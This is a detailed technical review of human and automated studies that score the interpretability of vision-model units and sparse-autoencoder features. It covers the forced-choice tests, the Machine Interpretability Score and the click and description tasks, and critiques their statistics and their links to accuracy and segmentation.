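Scores fell as accuracy rose when the examples were synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the two vision transformers, so this comparison covers only seven models. The decline may also be partly because the visualization method was developed on GoogLeNet, although they adjusted its two most important settings separately for each unit. With synthetic images, the ResNet-50 trained to withstand pixel changes scored significantly higher than every other model except GoogLeNet. Photographs were still much more helpful than synthetic images for every model.

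Scores varied far more between units within a model than between models. It isn't clear why, and how sparsely a unit activates did not predict its score.

### Less extreme photographs

To check whether a score of 80% means that people understand these units fairly well, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme photographs in the middle of the screen. In the mildest change, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. That is still a strong response, since only about 12,800 of the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training images would activate the unit more.

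Even so, scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. They fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which Zimmermann and colleagues tested only with photographs as examples. Units that were easy to predict in the original test did not reliably stay easy. People had apparently learned what a unit's most extreme images look like, which told them much less about its behaviour in general.

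The harder test may be unfair, because if a unit responds very strongly to dogs and fairly strongly to cars, people who have seen only nine photographs of dogs can't predict its response to a car. Against this, Zimmermann and colleagues reported that the activations of the units they inspected taper off smoothly, without a separate peak for a second kind of image. But responses to dogs and to cars could overlap in strength, so a smooth distribution doesn't show that the images have the same content throughout. Superposition may therefore explain part of the fall in scores. Nobody in this study took the harder test on the other seven models, and their order might be different on that test.

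### Replacing people with an image-similarity model

Human testing is expensive. The nine-model study cost about $12,000, and testing every unit of GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. DreamSim combines several vision networks that its developers fine-tuned on human judgments of similarity.

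Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating examples and $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two new photographs. If $f$ is DreamSim's similarity between two images, the similarity of a photograph $q$ to a set $E$ of $K$ examples is the average

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e).$$

Next, take the difference between its similarity to the strongly activating examples and its similarity to the weakly activating ones:

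$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

The correct choice is easy if $\Delta(q^+)$ is much larger than $\Delta(q^-)$. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) turns this into a probability and averages it over $N = 20$ trials for the same unit:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i,$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, as in the human test.

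The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly a difference in similarity turns into confidence. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose it using 5% of the human-scored units and give it as 0.16. Presumably they divide by 0.16, since they report scores of up to 0.99 and multiplying would give at most $\sigma(0.64) \approx 0.65$. This maximum follows because DreamSim's similarities are cosines between −1 and 1, so the expression in square brackets can't exceed 4.

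Suppose the parrot has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating examples and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, and the lorry has 0.3 and 0.4. Then $\Delta(q^+) = 0.3$, $\Delta(q^-) = -0.1$, and the bracket is 0.4. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, and $\sigma(2.5) \approx 0.92$.

### How well the automated score matches people

The MIS and the human score have a correlation of 0.80 across the individual units of the nine-model study. Each human score is based on only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that the resulting noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.82.

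For whole models, Pearson's coefficient is 0.98 and Spearman's is 0.94. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the 14 data points come from only nine models, two of which appear in several settings. If those settings are harder versions of the test, which lower all scores, much of the correlation reflects the difficulty of the test rather than differences between models. Two older similarity measures did about as well as DreamSim on this comparison, although their correlations for individual units were only 0.50 and 0.70.

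The best evidence for the MIS is that it predicted how well people would do on units no participant had seen. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel computed it for such units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and picked the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from each model. The highest group had an average MIS of 0.99 in both models, and the lowest had 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then tested 236 new participants on these units. People did best on the units with the highest MIS, worst on those with the lowest, and in between on randomly chosen ones. The correlation between MIS and human performance on the new units was 0.85.

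### A negative correlation across 835 models

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units from 835 models, nearly all from timm, a public library of vision models. They estimate that a human study of this size would cost over a billion dollars.

More accurate models tended to have lower scores. Pearson's $r$ is −0.5 and Spearman's $\rho$ is −0.55 in the text, but they are −0.54 and −0.59 in the plot of the same data. Either way, the correlation is moderate, and accuracy accounts for 25% to 29% of the variance in scores ($r^2$). The differences between models are also small. Their average scores all lie between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet has the highest.

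The easiest units score about 0.95 in nearly all models, so models differ mostly in their hardest units. Some models have a distinct group of units that score only slightly above 0.5. If 10% of a model's units score 0.55 and the rest score 0.90, the average is 0.865. If the hard group grows to 20%, the average drops to 0.83, even though the other units still score 0.90. A lower average can therefore mean that a model has more units that people can barely predict, even if its typical unit is no harder to predict.

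Higher accuracy may not itself lower the score, since part of the correlation could be due to architecture. Units in convolutional and linear layers score higher than units in normalization layers, and layer normalization scores lowest of the common layer types. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts use layer normalization, and many of the most accurate recent models belong to these families. Many models in timm are also closely related, so the 835 models are much weaker evidence than 835 independent ones would be. Every model had at least some training on ImageNet labels, so the result provides little evidence about foundation models trained without them, such as DINOv2 in its released form.

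Wider layers, in contrast, had more interpretable units, at least among convolutional and linear layers. We would expect this if width reduces superposition, and it agrees with what Bau and colleagues found when they widened AlexNet. A larger model's width could therefore make its units more interpretable, while something else that comes with higher accuracy makes them less so.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet. Its average score rose to about 0.93 during the first pass, mainly because of its later layers, then declined while accuracy continued to rise. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the decline. The researchers hypothesize that the network first learns detectors for simple features such as colours and basic shapes, which are easy to recognize but help accuracy only a little (blue makes a fish more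 likely), and that further training replaces them with more complex detectors that improve accuracy but are harder to understand. The experiment covers only one network.

The network's units scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of them depend strongly on colour. If a random unit responds most strongly to orange images, people can easily predict its responses, even though it detects nothing useful. A high score therefore shows only that a unit is predictable, and some of the decline during training may be unavoidable if units are to learn to detect anything useful.

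### What people score without useful examples

Another problem with the forced-choice test is that participants can answer correctly by elimination, which may explain why Borowski and colleagues were so often surprised by correct answers. Suppose the weakly activating examples are full of corn, the strongly activating ones have nothing obvious in common, and one of the two new photographs shows corn. The participant can pick the other photograph without any idea of what the unit responds to.

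Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps. They repeated the test on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 from the nine-model study, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give little or no information about what activates the unit, but the weakly activating examples were still informative.

If the test measured only knowledge of what activates a unit, participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 51.3% to 55.9%). Both scores are significantly above chance. The 6.4-point gap between them is about twice the gap between the two models' original scores of 83% and 80%.

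| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples (baseline) | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Original score minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of the remaining headroom | 0.575 | 0.569 |

Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline from the original score. ViT-B/32 then scores higher, with 26.4 points (which they round to 27) against 23, reversing the original order. They conclude that raw scores from this test can't be compared across models.

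Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, however. A model with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, and one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. Suppose people recognize the pattern in a share $k$ of trials and otherwise do as well as in the control experiment, with baseline $b$. The score is then $k + (1 - k)\,b$, and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}.$$

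For ResNet-50 this is $(0.83 - 0.60)/0.40 = 0.575$, and for ViT-B/32 it is $(0.80 - 0.536)/0.464 \approx 0.569$. Moving the baselines to the ends of their confidence intervals gives values between 0.55 and 0.59 for both models, so this correction doesn't support ranking one above the other.

It's also debatable whether elimination is a flaw. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel describe it as one of two ways to solve the task, and knowing what a unit does *not* respond to is knowing something about it. But most people mean much more than that by understanding a feature. A hospital that wants to know whether a unit responds to a lesion, for example, learns little from finding out that it doesn't respond to corn.

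The control experiment covers two of the nine models, and the baselines of the other seven could be higher or lower. These differences would hide a strong link with accuracy only if elimination helped people more on the less accurate models. That can't be ruled out, because the baselines of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 differ by more than their scores do.

The MIS has the same weakness, because its formula uses both sets of examples. Writing out the bracket gives

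$$\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-) = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^-, E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-)\big].$$

The first part is large when the correct photograph resembles the strongly activating examples more than the wrong one does. The second is large when the wrong photograph resembles the weakly activating examples, as in the corn example. In the example with the parrot and the lorry, the first part is 0.3 and the second is 0.1. If the strongly activating examples were useless, making the first part zero, the score would still be $\sigma(0.1/0.16) \approx 0.65$. So the negative correlation across 835 models could partly reflect how much elimination helps in each model. Recomputing the scores with only the first part would be an easy way to check this.

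### Are single units the wrong thing to test?

Even a forced-choice test with no shortcuts would measure only how predictable a model's units are. Under superposition, a unit can be hard to predict even if each feature that shares it would be easy to understand. A low score for units may just mean that the model's features lie along other directions, as with the rotated AlexNet.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes that features line up with units. They point out that participants did much better than chance, so units can't be meaningless. That is a fair reply to the claim that units are unrelated to features, but it doesn't help compare models, because some may have more superposition than others. Suppose people could predict 90% of responses for model A's features and 80% for model B's. If A mixes its features across units a lot and B hardly does, people might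 predict 80% of unit responses in both models, even though A's features are easier to predict.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which compares units with dictionary features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. They gave people a task similar to the forced-choice test, using convolutional networks. They report that testing units can mask differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

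Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel obtained scores that fit this account when they applied the MIS to sparse autoencoders. The units of one GoogLeNet layer averaged 0.912, and the autoencoder's features scored about the same. In a ResNet-50 layer, the units averaged 0.854, and features from an autoencoder with ten times as many entries reached up to 0.922. The GoogLeNet layer's lead of almost six points, more than half the range across the 835 models, disappeared when autoencoder features were scored instead of units, leaving the two layers about level. This comparison covers only one layer from each network, and the ResNet-50 figure is the best of eight settings, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally interpretable.

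The scores of dictionary features also depend on how researchers build the dictionary. In the same ResNet-50 layer, an autoencoder that used 233 features at a time on average scored 0.892, and one that used 41 scored 0.922. Researchers who compare models by these features have to keep such choices from favouring one model. Colin and colleagues used the same settings for all six of their vision transformers. In their clicking and description tasks, participants also can't answer by ruling out a second photograph.

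## Are the features of foundation models easier to locate and describe?

People find the features of foundation models harder to locate and describe than those of a supervised vision transformer of the same size. Colin and colleagues reported this in May 2026 after testing six models with their clicking and description tasks. The size of the gap depends on which heatmaps the researchers score people's clicks against. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable features, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

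### Selecting features from six models

Two of the six models, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, are supervised. The four foundation models are DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. ViT-B is the fair comparison for them because all five are base-sized, with 768 numbers per token. ViT-S has half as many.

Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers. Colin and colleagues used only representations from the output end of each model, since those are what people reuse. They took the last layer of the DINO models, the output of the vision encoder in CLIP and SigLIP, and the penultimate layer of the supervised models. They trained one sparse autoencoder per model on the patch tokens, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others.

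Only a few of these features matter for any one image. Colin and colleagues therefore started from 559 ImageNet images, the same for every model, and looked up which features each model relied on. They trained a linear layer to predict ImageNet categories from the frozen model, and for each image they took the three features that contributed most to the prediction. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient, meaning how much the category's score would rise per unit of extra activation. For a linear layer with weights $w_c$ for category $c$ that reads the rebuilt vector directly, the contribution of feature $i$ is

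$$z_i\,(w_c \cdot d_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ its direction in the dictionary. Suppose a photograph shows a mud turtle. One feature has an activation of 2 and adds 0.3 to the "mud turtle" score per unit, and another has an activation of 5 but adds only 0.05 per unit. Their contributions are 0.6 and 0.25, so the less active feature ranks higher.

Because the study starts from the same images for each model, the features it compares do similar jobs. For example, people see the feature that each model relies on most to recognize a mud turtle. However, the study covers only features that help to tell ImageNet categories apart. A foundation model may have many others that are useful for outlining objects or judging depth, and these could be easier or harder to understand.

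Selecting three features for each of 559 images gives 1,677 selections per model, but the same feature can be selected for many images. Colin and colleagues also excluded "dense" features, which are active on most inputs and don't represent anything specific. This left 1,305 different features for ViT-B, 1,119 for DINOv2, 1,018 for DINOv3, 1,012 for ViT-S, 896 for SigLIP and only 545 for CLIP, whose predictions evidently draw on the same features repeatedly.

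That is 5,895 features, compared with 767 units in the nine-model study. Colin and colleagues chose this breadth after a pilot with 80 units of DINOv2. They drew smaller samples from the pilot data and checked how far the resulting scores differed from the full score of 0.556. The standard deviation was 0.014 for 30 units with all their trials, and 0.038 for all 80 units with only one trial each. For samples of 60 units it was just 0.006, but this understates the error because 60 units out of 80 are bound to resemble the 80. Scaling from their ten-unit samples (0.029) suggests about 0.012 for 60 units from a much larger population, but testing more features is still the better use of the money.

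About 440 people took part through the recruitment platform Prolific. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four attention checks correctly and didn't take an unusually long or short time. About 4,470 responses are descriptions and about 8,900 are clicks. The clicks average 1.5 per feature, which is too few to rate any single feature but enough to estimate a model's median over hundreds of features.

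### Scoring a click

In both tasks, people first study the explanation panel of images and heatmaps. In the click task, a new photograph appears below the panel, and they click where the feature should be active. The instructions warn that the feature may not be about the main object in the image.

Colin and colleagues compute a RISE heatmap for the new photograph, smooth it, and look up its value at the clicked pixel. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than this, so that a click on the hottest pixel has $p = 1$. They could have used $p$ itself as the score, but heatmaps differ in shape. Some features are active in one small spot, and others across half the image. They therefore also compute $p_\mu$, the percentile rank of the heatmap's mean value, and stretch the scale so that a click at the mean scores 0.5. In slightly simplified form, the score is

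$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the mean is at the 70th percentile, a click at the 90th scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2/0.3 \approx 0.83$. A click at the 35th percentile, halfway between the coldest pixel and the mean, scores 0.25.

A model's localizability is its median score, which is 0.86 for ViT-B and 0.71 for DINOv2. If the mean were at the 70th percentile in both models, the typical click would land in the hottest 8% of the image for ViT-B and the hottest 17% for DINOv2.

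### What a random click scores

In an early draft on Colin's website, Colin and colleagues stated that a participant who clicks at random scores 0.5 on average, whether the feature is active in one spot or all over the image. That is true only in a special case. If we ignore ties, the percentile of a random pixel is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a random click lands above the mean with probability $1 - p_\mu$. Scores there are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and average 0.75. Below the mean they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. The expected score is therefore

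$$E[s] = 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) + 0.25\,p_\mu = 0.75 - \frac{p_\mu}{2}.$$

With the mean activation at the 70th percentile, a random click scores 0.40 on average. It would average 0.5 only if the mean were at the 50th percentile. Colin and colleagues dropped the sentence from later versions, where 0.5 is the score for a click at the mean activation.

Someone who knows which region is hotter than average, but not where within it the feature peaks, scores 0.75 on average for any feature, so the formula is fair in that respect. The average score of a random click, however, depends on the feature. When a feature is active in one small spot, a few very hot pixels pull the mean above most of the others, so $p_\mu$ is high. When a feature is active over a wide area, the mean is closer to the median, and a random click is more likely to land above it. A random click scores 0.35 on average when $p_\mu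 = 0.8$ and 0.475 when $p_\mu = 0.55$.

Models with diffuse features therefore have an advantage. Colin and colleagues found that these are mostly the foundation models, so the flaw probably hurts the supervised models and makes the gap look smaller than it is. Among the foundation models, it would hurt DINOv3, whose training keeps patch features local. Readers can't correct for this from the published figures because the paper doesn't report where the mean falls in each model. Colin and colleagues could recompute everything from their existing clicks by subtracting each heatmap's own random score.

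People who haven't understood a feature will also probably click on the main object rather than at random, despite the warning in the instructions. Such clicks may often score well because Colin and colleagues chose features for their contribution to recognizing the labelled object. This shortcut resembles the process of elimination in the forced-choice test, and it could raise scores more for some models than for others. A version of the click task with an uninformative panel, like the control experiment on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, would measure how much the shortcut raises each model's score.

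### Scoring a description

In the other task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues used about 300 features per model, spread evenly over the range of click scores, and collected about 2.5 descriptions per feature. They first called the result nameability, but in the revised paper they call it semanticity and give it two scores, for plausibility and agreement.

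Plausibility is how well a description fits the images. For each of the nine photographs on the panel, Colin and colleagues cut out a square of 96 × 96 pixels around the hottest point of the heatmap, about a fifth of the image. CLIP's image encoder turns each crop into a vector $c_j$, its text encoder turns the description into a vector $t$, and the score is the average cosine similarity:

$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9} \cos(t, c_j).$$

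Scoring descriptions against crops favors precise ones. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 against whole photographs, but against crops the first scores 0.261 and the second 0.290.

CLIP's similarity scores for texts and images are low even for good matches. Scores in the study run from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with crops from a different feature scores 0.19 on average. A difference of 0.02 between two models is therefore larger than it looks.

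Agreement measures how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature match. It helps when CLIP represents a feature's images badly, because a description can then get a low plausibility score even though everyone sees the same thing. But people can also agree on a wrong description.

Plausibility has the same difficulty, because a description that fits the crops gets a high score even if it names something that only tends to appear when the feature is active. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's similarity is only a proxy. The tested models can't be used to check a description directly, because they have no reliable way of matching a sentence with one of their own features. A click, by contrast, is scored by the tested model's own response to a new image.

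### Results for the six models

The table gives localizability on a scale of 0 to 100. Localizability and plausibility are medians, and confidence is an average.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
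| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scores higher than all four foundation models on both measures, and all of these differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). On localizability, CLIP and DINOv3 score a little over 6 points lower than ViT-B, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 15 points lower. On plausibility, where the chance level is 0.19, ViT-B scores 0.083 above chance and SigLIP 0.063, about three quarters as much. CLIP's margin above chance is about 92% of ViT-B's, and the two DINO models' margins are about 84%.

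Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are consistently less interpretable than supervised ones. The comparison with ViT-S supports this less clearly than the comparison with ViT-B. ViT-S leads all the foundation models on plausibility but is less than one point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability.

The two measures give similar rankings, with a Pearson correlation of 0.84 across the six models (p = 0.036). Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that both tasks measure a stable property of the representations, since pointing and writing have little in common. But both tasks use the same explanation panel, so if the synthetic images or the RISE heatmaps work less well for some models, people will do worse on both tasks with those models, even if the features are no harder to understand.

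### Why ViT-B is ahead

Colin and colleagues suggest that CLIP, SigLIP and the DINO models score lower than ViT-B because all four were pretrained on broad data. Neither training with captions nor training without labels or text can explain the gap alone, because CLIP and SigLIP learn from captions and the DINO models learn without any text. The researchers speculate that models pretrained on broad data develop "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but don't match anything a person would notice.

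A simpler explanation is that ViT-B learned to sort images into labelled categories, and the study uses ImageNet photographs to select and display features. Features built around categories such as "mud turtle" are easy to locate and already have names.

Neither explanation accounts for the differences among the foundation models. DINOv3 uses an enlarged and modified version of DINOv2's training method, yet it scores 8.6 points higher on localizability. CLIP and SigLIP both learn to match images with captions, but CLIP scores 8.3 points higher. Each difference is larger than the gap between ViT-B and the better model of the pair. Broad pretraining alone therefore doesn't fully explain why the features of DINOv2 and SigLIP are so hard to localize. Colin and colleagues attribute DINOv3's better score to the loss that keeps its patch features local.

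### High confidence in DINOv2

People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 ranks last on localizability and second to last on plausibility. Among the other five models, confidence falls in roughly the same order as localizability, from ViT-B down to SigLIP. The differences are small, and DINOv2 leads ViT-B by only 0.07 on a five-point scale. But if confidence tracked understanding, DINOv2's confidence score should be close to SigLIP's 3.38.

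Colin and colleagues didn't test what causes this. One possible cause, though probably not the main one, is that the nine photographs for a DINOv2 feature share an obvious subject while the feature responds to something else in them. For example, nine photographs of lighthouses are easy to describe confidently as "lighthouse", even if the feature is active along the shoreline. Clicks on the lighthouse would then miss, and the description would fit crops of the shore poorly. If this were common, DINOv2's descriptions should fit whole photographs better than crops, but they fit slightly worse (0.256 against 0.259), much like those of the other foundation models.

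Whatever the cause, researchers who judge a model's features by how clear they seem could easily overrate the interpretability of DINOv2's features. Colin and colleagues note that earlier work had treated these features as a reference for interpretable representations. The hospital from the first section would have a similar problem if it asked its radiologists whether a model's features made sense but didn't check whether they could predict what the features do.

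### ImageNet accuracy

Colin and colleagues measured capability by the accuracy of the linear layer they trained on each frozen model. Spearman's correlation with ImageNet accuracy is −0.48 for localizability (p = 0.33), −0.60 for plausibility (p = 0.21) and −0.48 for agreement. None of these correlations is significant, and neither are those with segmentation or with grouping pixels into objects.

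All three coefficients for ImageNet are negative because the foundation models are more accurate and the supervised models are more interpretable. Accuracy is also a poor predictor of interpretability among the foundation models. DINOv2 and SigLIP are about as accurate as CLIP, but they score more than 8 points lower on localizability.

Colin and colleagues found correlations of −0.48 and −0.60 between capability and interpretability, about as strong as the −0.55 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found across 835 models with their automated score. The main difference is that Colin and colleagues had only six models, too few to tell such a correlation from chance. Their results don't quite support their description of capability and interpretability as uncorrelated and "largely orthogonal". The study gives no support to the idea that better models have more interpretable features, but it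 leaves open whether they have less interpretable ones.

### Other scoring encoders and a second SAE seed

Colin and colleagues scored descriptions with the same CLIP model whose features they were testing, which might have favoured CLIP. In the revised paper, they scored all the descriptions again with six other models that match text and images, including SigLIP. The two supervised models took the top two places and SigLIP came last with all seven scoring models, even when SigLIP was used for the scoring.

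CLIP's position is less certain. With six of the encoders, it ranks third or ties for third. With BLIP, which is outside the CLIP and SigLIP families, it drops to fifth, scoring 0.316, well behind DINOv2 (0.372) and DINOv3 (0.370). Scores for individual descriptions correlate with the original ones at 0.70 to 0.91 in the paper's table, although the text gives 0.74 to 0.94. Using larger or smaller crops did not change the order of the models.

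Another check retrains the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a second seed, which sets a different random starting point. Two SAEs with different seeds can learn different dictionaries from the same vectors, so differences between vision models that appeared with only one seed would be accidents of the dictionary. However, a new seed doesn't change the SAE's design, which also affected scores in the ResNet-50 layer that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel examined. A different design might change the scores of some vision models more than others.

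### Scoring the same clicks with other heatmaps

RISE only estimates where a feature is active, so in the most informative check, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. Like RISE, HSIC covers parts of the image, but it measures how strongly the feature's activation depends statistically on whether each part is visible.

| Model | Localizability with RISE | Localizability with HSIC | Change |
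|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | −11.1 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | −12.2 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | −6.1 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | −7.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | −7.5 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | −13.6 |

All six scores fall, but by different amounts. A drop is expected because the participants had learned each feature from RISE heatmaps. ViT-B stays first, though its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S drops from second to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. SigLIP replaces DINOv2 in last place, 7 points behind it.

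The rankings from the two methods have a Spearman correlation of 0.71 (p = 0.11), and Colin and colleagues conclude that the main pattern isn't specific to RISE. That is true of ViT-B's first place and the low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP, but not of the conclusion that every foundation model is less interpretable than the supervised baselines. With the method other than RISE, DINOv3 and CLIP beat one of the two baselines by about 3 points and nearly match the other, so the localizability evidence that these two models are worse than supervised ones depends heavily on RISE. The plausibility scores are better evidence because the supervised models keep the top two places with all seven encoders, although the crops used for those scores also come from RISE heatmaps.

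It isn't obvious which heatmap is more accurate. A sparse autoencoder on patch tokens also gives the feature's activation on every patch, and clicks could be scored against that grid without any estimate. But self-attention mixes information between patches, so a feature can be active on one patch because of something in another. Someone who correctly clicks on the cause would then get a low score.

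### Peer review and replication

Colin and colleagues listed the study as under review in May 2026, and they still described it as unpublished on their project page in June. In the early draft, they promised to release the responses and analysis scripts once a venue accepts the paper. With those data, other researchers could correct the click scores for chance without running a new experiment.

The closest thing to a replication is *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026) by Colin, Oliver and Serre, three of the four researchers who ran the six-model study. They also asked people to predict where sparse autoencoder features would be active in a new image, and self-supervised and foundation models again scored lower than supervised ones. Because the researchers overlap and the task is very similar, this adds little independent evidence.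 A replication by another group, with different explanation panels and photographs from outside ImageNet, would be more useful.

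## Does performance on segmentation and tracking go with interpretability?

Among the six models that Colin and colleagues tested, those that segment images better don't have features that people find easier to understand. The correlation is negative but not statistically significant. A literature search found no study that directly compares tracking performance with interpretability.

### What classification leaves out

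Models that classify equally well can still differ a lot on segmentation and tracking. Siméoni and colleagues compared base-sized versions of DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. On ImageNet with revised labels, the three are within 0.3 points of each other. On ADE20K segmentation, they range from 41.6 to 51.8 mIoU. On DAVIS, a set of short videos with outlined objects, their tracking scores range from 63.2 to 77.2.

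A classifier can work from a single vector for the whole image, so it doesn't matter where in the image the evidence for "dog" came from. Segmentation and tracking use the patch tokens, each of which must carry information about its own location. If self-attention has spread the evidence for "dog" into the tokens for the surrounding grass, the classifier may do just as well, but the segmentation of the dog will include some of the grass.

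Similarly, people can click on a feature that is active only on a bird's beak, but not on one that is weakly active over half the image. The sparse autoencoders in the human study also take the patch tokens as input, so it is reasonable to expect localizability to rise with segmentation scores, even if it doesn't rise with classification accuracy.

However, a linear probe can combine features, while a person in the click task sees only one at a time. Suppose one feature has an activation of 1 on a dog and the grass around it, and another has an activation of 1 on the grass only. The probe can subtract the second from the first and get exactly the dog. A person asked to locate the first feature still has to work out what the dog and the grass have in common.

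### Segmentation on ADE20K

For the linear probe on ADE20K, Siméoni and colleagues normalize the final vector of every patch and apply the same linear layer to all of them. This produces a coarse grid of predictions, which they compare with the labelled pixels. They resize the images so that every model processes 1,024 patches.

Colin and colleagues followed this method but used images of 224 × 224 pixels, because their supervised models don't accept other sizes. This leaves 196 patches per image, or 256 for DINOv2, which gives it a slightly finer grid than the others. Their code reproduces DINOv3's published results at 512 × 512, so the low resolution is the main difference. It makes the benchmark more a test of rough layout than of exact outlines.

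The table shows how the scores on each benchmark correlate with the three measures of interpretability.

| Benchmark | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.48 (p = 0.33) | −0.60 (p = 0.21) | −0.48 (p = 0.33) |
| ADE20K segmentation | −0.54 (p = 0.27) | −0.77 (p = 0.072) | −0.69 (p = 0.13) |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 (p = 0.82) | 0.09 (p = 0.87) | −0.12 (p = 0.82) |

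All three coefficients for segmentation are more negative than those for classification, which is the opposite of what the argument about location predicts. The −0.77 for plausibility comes closest to significance. But with nine independent tests and no real correlations, there would be about a 49% chance of at least one p-value this low. (These nine overlap, so the true chance is probably somewhat lower.)

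The paper labels all of these as Spearman correlations, but some of them are probably Pearson's. With six models and no ties, Spearman's coefficient can be −0.66 or −0.71 but not −0.69. Pearson's coefficient can be large because of a wide gap between two groups of models, even if there is no trend within either group.

Supervised models may segment poorly even when they classify well. Their training adjusts the patch tokens only through their effect on the predicted category, so the tokens may describe their own locations poorly. Siméoni and colleagues found a large difference between classification and segmentation performance in ConvNeXts. Their largest supervised ConvNeXt scored 89.6% on ImageNet with the revised labels, against 88.9% for the same design trained to imitate DINOv3. On the ADE20K segmentation benchmark, the supervised network scored 33.3, against 47.8. If supervised vision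 transformers have the same weakness, two of the six models in the human study combine poor segmentation with high interpretability. The negative correlations, like those with ImageNet accuracy, would then mostly reflect the difference between supervised and foundation models.

### Grouping patches into objects

The grouping benchmark, from *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a probe can use the vectors of two patches to tell if they belong to the same object. This is a narrower question than segmentation, because the probe has to separate two neighbouring cars that segmentation would both label "car".

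An ordinary linear probe can't do this well. It gives each patch a number $u$ and adds the two numbers to a constant $b$. Suppose all patches of a cat have the number $u_c$ and all patches of a dog have $u_d$. Then

$$s(\text{cat},\text{cat}) = 2u_c + b, \qquad s(\text{dog},\text{dog}) = 2u_d + b, \qquad s(\text{cat},\text{dog}) = u_c + u_d + b.$$

The score of the mixed pair is the average of the other two, so it can never be lower than both. Li and colleagues therefore use a quadratic probe,

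$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big),$$

which projects both patches into a smaller space and takes a dot product. This can be high for two cat patches and for two dog patches, and low for a cat patch with a dog patch.

Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. The probe reached 87.5% accuracy on DINOv2's base model and 90.2% on its large one. On the other models, all of them large, it reached 84.2% for a supervised vision transformer, 82.9% for CLIP, and only 76.3% for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden pixels.

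These results suggest why the correlations for grouping are close to zero and not negative. The supervised model is slightly better than CLIP at grouping, so the supervised models in the human study probably don't rank last on it. DINOv2's patches carry the clearest information about which of them belong together, but people locate its features least accurately of the six models when scoring uses RISE heatmaps.

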